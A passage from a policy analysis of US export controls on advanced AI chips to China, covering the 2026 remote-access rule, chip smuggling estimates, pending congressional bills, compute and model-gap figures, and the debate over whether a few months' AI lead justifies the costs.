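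The remote-access control applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That equals about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Leading AI companies train models on tens of thousands of chips, so the limit should cover large-scale training without affecting small customers. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit also applies to data centres networked to work as one, so operators can't avoid it by spreading the work across sites.

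A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips must also get a licence once it passes the limit. Centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or face restrictions on future chips. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. These systems can use the same kinds of chips as a language model, so the exemption will be hard to police from outside the data centre.

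The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) promises case-by-case review of applications rather than a ban. But under the January rule, a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary that wants to own the chips faces a presumption of denial. Renting a large cluster may therefore remain easier than buying one, depending on how officials decide the cases.

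The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. This arrangement guards against diversion and favours American exporters of computing services, though it probably annoys governments that the administration wants as customers for American AI. The Commerce Department has said it may restrict trade with countries that tolerate evasion.

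BIS presumes that an advanced processor made at a foundry is a controlled AI chip. It removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption for designers that are based, or have parent companies based, in countries where AI chips need a licence. This will make it harder for a Chinese designer to get TSMC to make an AI chip by describing it as a less powerful chip. The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

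The rule's timing was partly due to a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. According to Stan, American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the affair. Officials had probably started work on it earlier, since *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, described the rule as "long-awaited".

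The case against Megaspeed remains an allegation. Huang, who was back in the job by then, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China, but his statement was about smuggling in general.

### Bills awaiting a vote

BIS can change its rules without Congress's approval, as it did with the H200. Three bills would limit that freedom, and in July 2026 legislators moved to add them to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described the move as a new escalation. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that by November lawmakers and advocates thought the Huang affair had made the bills more likely to pass.

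Faisal, drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting, describes what each would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers remote access through data centres abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sold abroad.
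- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

BIS already reviews Blackwell chips under a presumption of denial, so the Blackwell ban would mainly stop the administration from relaxing that policy as it did for the H200. The MATCH Act returns to the machines that the commission cared about most, but treats allies differently. The commission hoped that new American factories would replace some of the orders ASML lost in China, whereas the bill gives allies a deadline. ASML still expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. Negotiators have softened the servicing provision, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted tools in China rather than face an outright ban.

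Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the measures on December 3. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called this "a significant endorsement". Faisal described Scott's approval as the last one the bills needed to join the defence package. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and the package still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

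## Who argues for each approach today, and what does the evidence show?

*Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, divides the debate into two sides. On one side, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and many of Washington's China hawks want tighter controls. On the other, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other technology figures with influence in the White House would rather sell to China. Companies on both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese models and Nvidia sells chips.

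Hardly anyone now argues for promotion alone. Wessner (2026) comes fairly close in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*. He thinks controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead, and he wants a few targeted restrictions alongside sustained investment in innovation. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* emphasizes keeping foreign talent and improving education. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), Fedasiuk (2026) argues that the United States should export its compute widely but not to China, which combines the newer meaning of "promote" with protection.

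Gina Raimondo ran both policies as President Biden's Commerce Secretary. In a Wall Street Journal interview (Ward and Fitch, 2024, *Raimondo: U.S. Needs to Invest to Win Chip Race*), she called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" and said the CHIPS and Science Act mattered more than export controls. Three weeks earlier, her department had restricted China's access to high-bandwidth memory, and three weeks later it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Her position makes sense if controls only buy time for investment to work, as the commission argued in 2021. But she was about to leave office, and the incoming president had attacked the CHIPS Act, so she had an obvious reason to promote it.

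### How much compute have the controls kept from China?

The United States has a large lead over China in making AI chips. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States (presumably including the chips that TSMC makes for American companies). The US figure is at least 43 times Huawei's.

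The US lead in usable compute is much smaller. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. The lead is smaller partly because these figures cover capacity built up over several years, and because Huawei isn't China's only chipmaker. But much of the difference must come from China's use of American chips. Blablová and Rahman, in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied primarily on Nvidia. Chinese companies bought some of those chips legally, rented others abroad and got others through smugglers.

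Nobody has a reliable public count of the smuggled chips. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China, excluding chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted that to as many as 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt per chip. But a server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so a little over a million is more likely. For comparison, *Jensen Huang and the future of the AI boom* (Azhar, 2026) says Nvidia sold nearly 14 million flagship AI chips in the five years to 2026.

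The 1.5-gigawatt figure comes from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it. In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) supported the figure with public trade data. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where it was made. China reports receiving servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China, which means many servers arrive through third countries.

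That alone doesn't prove smuggling, because the customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. SemiAnalysis therefore looked at prices and found that units shipped through Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for an ordinary server. The firm estimates the visible trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips. That is a serious failure of enforcement, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the chips that the 1.5 gigawatts implies. The rest would have to come from earlier years or from routes these figures don't cover. SemiAnalysis thinks the largest route is re-export from the United States.

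Rhodium Group's scenarios show how much these leaks matter. Under strict enforcement, the government stops smuggling, restricts remote access and withdraws permission to sell the H200. Under a transactional policy, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud companies. The table gives Rhodium's projections of US compute as a multiple of the compute Chinese firms can use, including what they rent.

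| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Rhodium projects a 2027 multiple of 6 without strict enforcement and twice that with it. By 2030, Chinese chip output would affect the multiple more than American policy would. Under strict enforcement, the multiple would be 17 if that output grows slowly and 5 if it grows quickly. These projections depend on assumed policies, and Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two enforcement scenarios, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

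China's shortage of capital matters too. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan contrasted Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. According to Brookings, the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Even with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese companies would have bought fewer of them than American companies did.

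Chinese models trail American ones by much less than the compute figures suggest. Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in mid-November 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence had measured a performance gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%, though China Daily is a state newspaper. Percentages like these can also mislead, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, even if one country reaches each score many months after the other.

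Forecasts for Chinese AI have worsened since the November rule. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes the US lead growing from between three and six months to nine. Neither figure can measure the rule's effect, because developers trained the current models on compute they obtained before it. There are early signs of an effect on investment, though. Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, reported for the Associated Press that Alibaba thought the rule might affect some of its data centre plans abroad.

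Chinese companies also keep up by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China could do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets from the United States, including smuggled chips and distilled models. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot and is comparatively easy to fix. If they're right, American AI companies could extend their lead by guarding their models better, without new chip rules.

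### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Huang argues that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. Chinese production has grown fast. *Escape Velocity*, by the commercial research firm Futurum, reports a 13.9-fold increase over nine quarters in what it calls Huawei's "silicon ramp". The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls bought time but also produced an innovation system in China that no longer depends on the West.

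But Huawei started from so little that its output is still only 1% to 2% of the American total. Its chips are also worse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's next chip was going to be weaker than the best one it already had. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* didn't expect any Chinese chip to match the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, until the end of 2027.

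These problems are partly due to the controls on chipmaking tools. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print the finest layers of a chip in several passes on older equipment, which costs more and spoils more chips. Each of Huawei's main AI processors also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Futurum thinks the supply of these stacks limits China's AI build-out more than the supply of processors does. Futurum expects China to overcome the shortage around 2028.

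SMIC's output is hard to estimate because TSMC made some of Huawei's processors despite the controls, and ChinaTalk's speaker said nobody knew how many. If TSMC made more of them than analysts assume, SMIC is doing worse than Huawei's shipments suggest.

Some of this would probably have happened anyway. China had a chip plan in 2014, and *Race For The Future*, an advocacy paper from the Lexington Institute, traces Xi Jinping's broader plan to overtake American technology to 2015. China's first national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and the second raised about 204 billion in 2019. The newsletter AI Central points to the third, which raised 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) in May 2024. If the third fund had grown over the second at the same rate as the second grew over the first, it would have raised about 300 billion yuan. By this crude measure, most of its money would have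 come anyway.

Three funds are weak evidence of a trend, and the second followed American sanctions on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei, so it may be partly a response to American pressure. Looking only at the funds also leaves out what is probably the best part of Huang's argument, that controls gave Chinese AI companies a reason to buy Chinese chips.

Huang's argument is weaker because Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 when Washington allowed them, and because sales of the H200 have stopped. It is hard to keep a country dependent on chips that its government doesn't want it to buy. AI Central blames Washington's reversals, which it says showed Chinese planners that they could lose access to American chips at any time. If so, a stable policy of selling might have worked better, but Beijing probably wouldn't believe a promise of stability now.

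Suppose Huang is right that strict enforcement would make Chinese chip output grow quickly, while a transactional policy would keep growth slow. Under Rhodium's projections, the United States would then have five times China's compute in 2030 with either policy, and a larger lead in 2027 with strict enforcement. If Chinese output would grow at the same speed under both policies, strict enforcement would give the United States a larger lead in both years. Huang's argument therefore depends mostly on what happens after 2030, when a China with its own fast-growing chip industry would no longer need Nvidia.

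SemiAnalysis favours restricting chipmaking tools over restricting remote access to chips. It prefers that Chinese companies rent chips outside China, because American companies earn the profits and the US government can watch what the renters do and cut them off almost immediately. None of this is possible with a chip smuggled into Shenzhen. But rented chips train Chinese models just as well as owned ones do, and cutting off a developer's access doesn't take away a model it has already finished.

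### What do lost sales cost American research?

The best evidence that controls hurt American firms comes from a 2024 study by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls with similar firms. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict, a loss of $130 billion in market value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. Many also dropped Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and the economists found no sign that the suppliers replaced their lost customers with new ones at home or in allied countries.

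That last finding is some evidence against the commission's hope that promotion would create such replacement customers. But the study covers many kinds of suppliers, and lower share prices don't show that suppliers cut research.

It is hard to see any damage from export controls in Nvidia's accounts. Its revenue rose from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025, and its research spending rose from $7.3 billion to $12.9 billion. Even its sales to China, including Hong Kong, roughly tripled to about $17 billion, because it kept designing chips that fell just under the limits. Research spending fell from 27% of revenue to 10%, so a lack of revenue can't have limited it.

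Nvidia would presumably have earned even more without controls. But for much of this period, customers elsewhere wanted more AI chips than it could supply, so it could usually sell them the chips it couldn't sell in China. If demand for AI chips fell, Nvidia could no longer make up for lost Chinese sales this way.

Toolmakers didn't have a boom on that scale to offset their losses. When the 2022 controls came out, Rhodium Group's *Appendix Freeze in Place* (2022) estimated that four American toolmakers would lose between $1.4 billion and $5.2 billion in annual sales, or 3% to 10% of their combined revenue. Such companies spend roughly a tenth of revenue on research, so if research spending fell in proportion to sales, it would drop by $140 million to $520 million a year. The commission's proposed $12 billion over five years for chip research would have covered that several times over. The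 actual losses may well have been smaller, since China spent $38 billion with the major foreign toolmakers in 2024.

Controls can also deprive American companies of research they get for free. SemiAnalysis notes that American startups rely on open Chinese models, that Chinese labs publish software for running models more efficiently, and that Nvidia and AMD employ engineers in China who improve their products. Nobody seems to have estimated the dollar value of these benefits. On the other hand, Wang observes that Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because they get far more compute there, and controls strengthen that incentive.

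### Is a lead of a few months worth the cost?

People who accept all of these estimates can still disagree about how much a short lead matters, because they disagree about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. In its complete form, which doesn't exist yet, models would design their successors without human help. The first country to reach that point might pull ahead quickly, so a six-month lead could be decisive. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes strategists who expect the winner to found a "hundred-year dynasty".

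Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this prospect calls for caution at home. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on November 30, 2026, he announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In Rhodium's summary of the argument, the United States can safely hold back its own development only if China slows down as well. On this view, each month that export controls add to the lead gives American companies another month for safety work. If every American company joined in, which they haven't, a six-week delay would use up about a fifth of a lead of six to nine months.

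Huang sees AI that helps build AI as one more step in ordinary technical progress. Engineers have long used software to design chips and write code, and no country gained total dominance by doing it first. If he's right, a lead of some months gives only a temporary commercial advantage, and giving up a large market to protect it doesn't seem worthwhile.

The recent evidence leans towards Amodei's view, though it comes largely from his own company. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. This is far from a runaway process, and progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to harder ones, but the speed-up is larger than Huang's account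 would suggest.

Parrack doubts that the US lead in months is the right thing to protect. He argues that the US could slow down and still keep its real advantage, compute, which becomes more valuable as AI improves. With more compute, a country can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and more AI workers across the economy. A country with nine times the compute could therefore pause and later regain its lead over a rival that had caught up. He considers several ways this might fail. For example, China might pool its compute in one project while American companies keep theirs separate, or export controls might fail during the pause. If the risk to export controls is serious, a slowdown makes enforcing them more important.

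Brookings suggests that the two countries may be pursuing different goals. Chinese policymakers care more about making models cheap and efficient and getting businesses to use them than about building the most capable system first. A nine-month US lead in the most capable models would do little to stop factories and offices around the world from adopting Chinese ones.

Others reject the race. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, argued with Alvin Graylin in MIT Technology Review in January 2025 that neither the United States nor China can win an AI arms race. They wanted the two governments to cooperate on the dangers of AI, which threaten both countries whoever is ahead. The worry is that when each side believes the other is about to win, neither can easily stop to test a system it has doubts about. Controls can make this worse, because Beijing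 has reason to see them as an attempt to keep China down, which makes it less likely to trust American safety proposals.

Amodei would answer that an American company with a secure lead can slow down without asking Beijing. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) takes a position between his and Triolo's. It argues that if the United States slows down, it must also make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return. Controls might help secure that restraint if Washington were willing to relax them as part of a deal, but the bills in Congress would leave the president less room to offer one.
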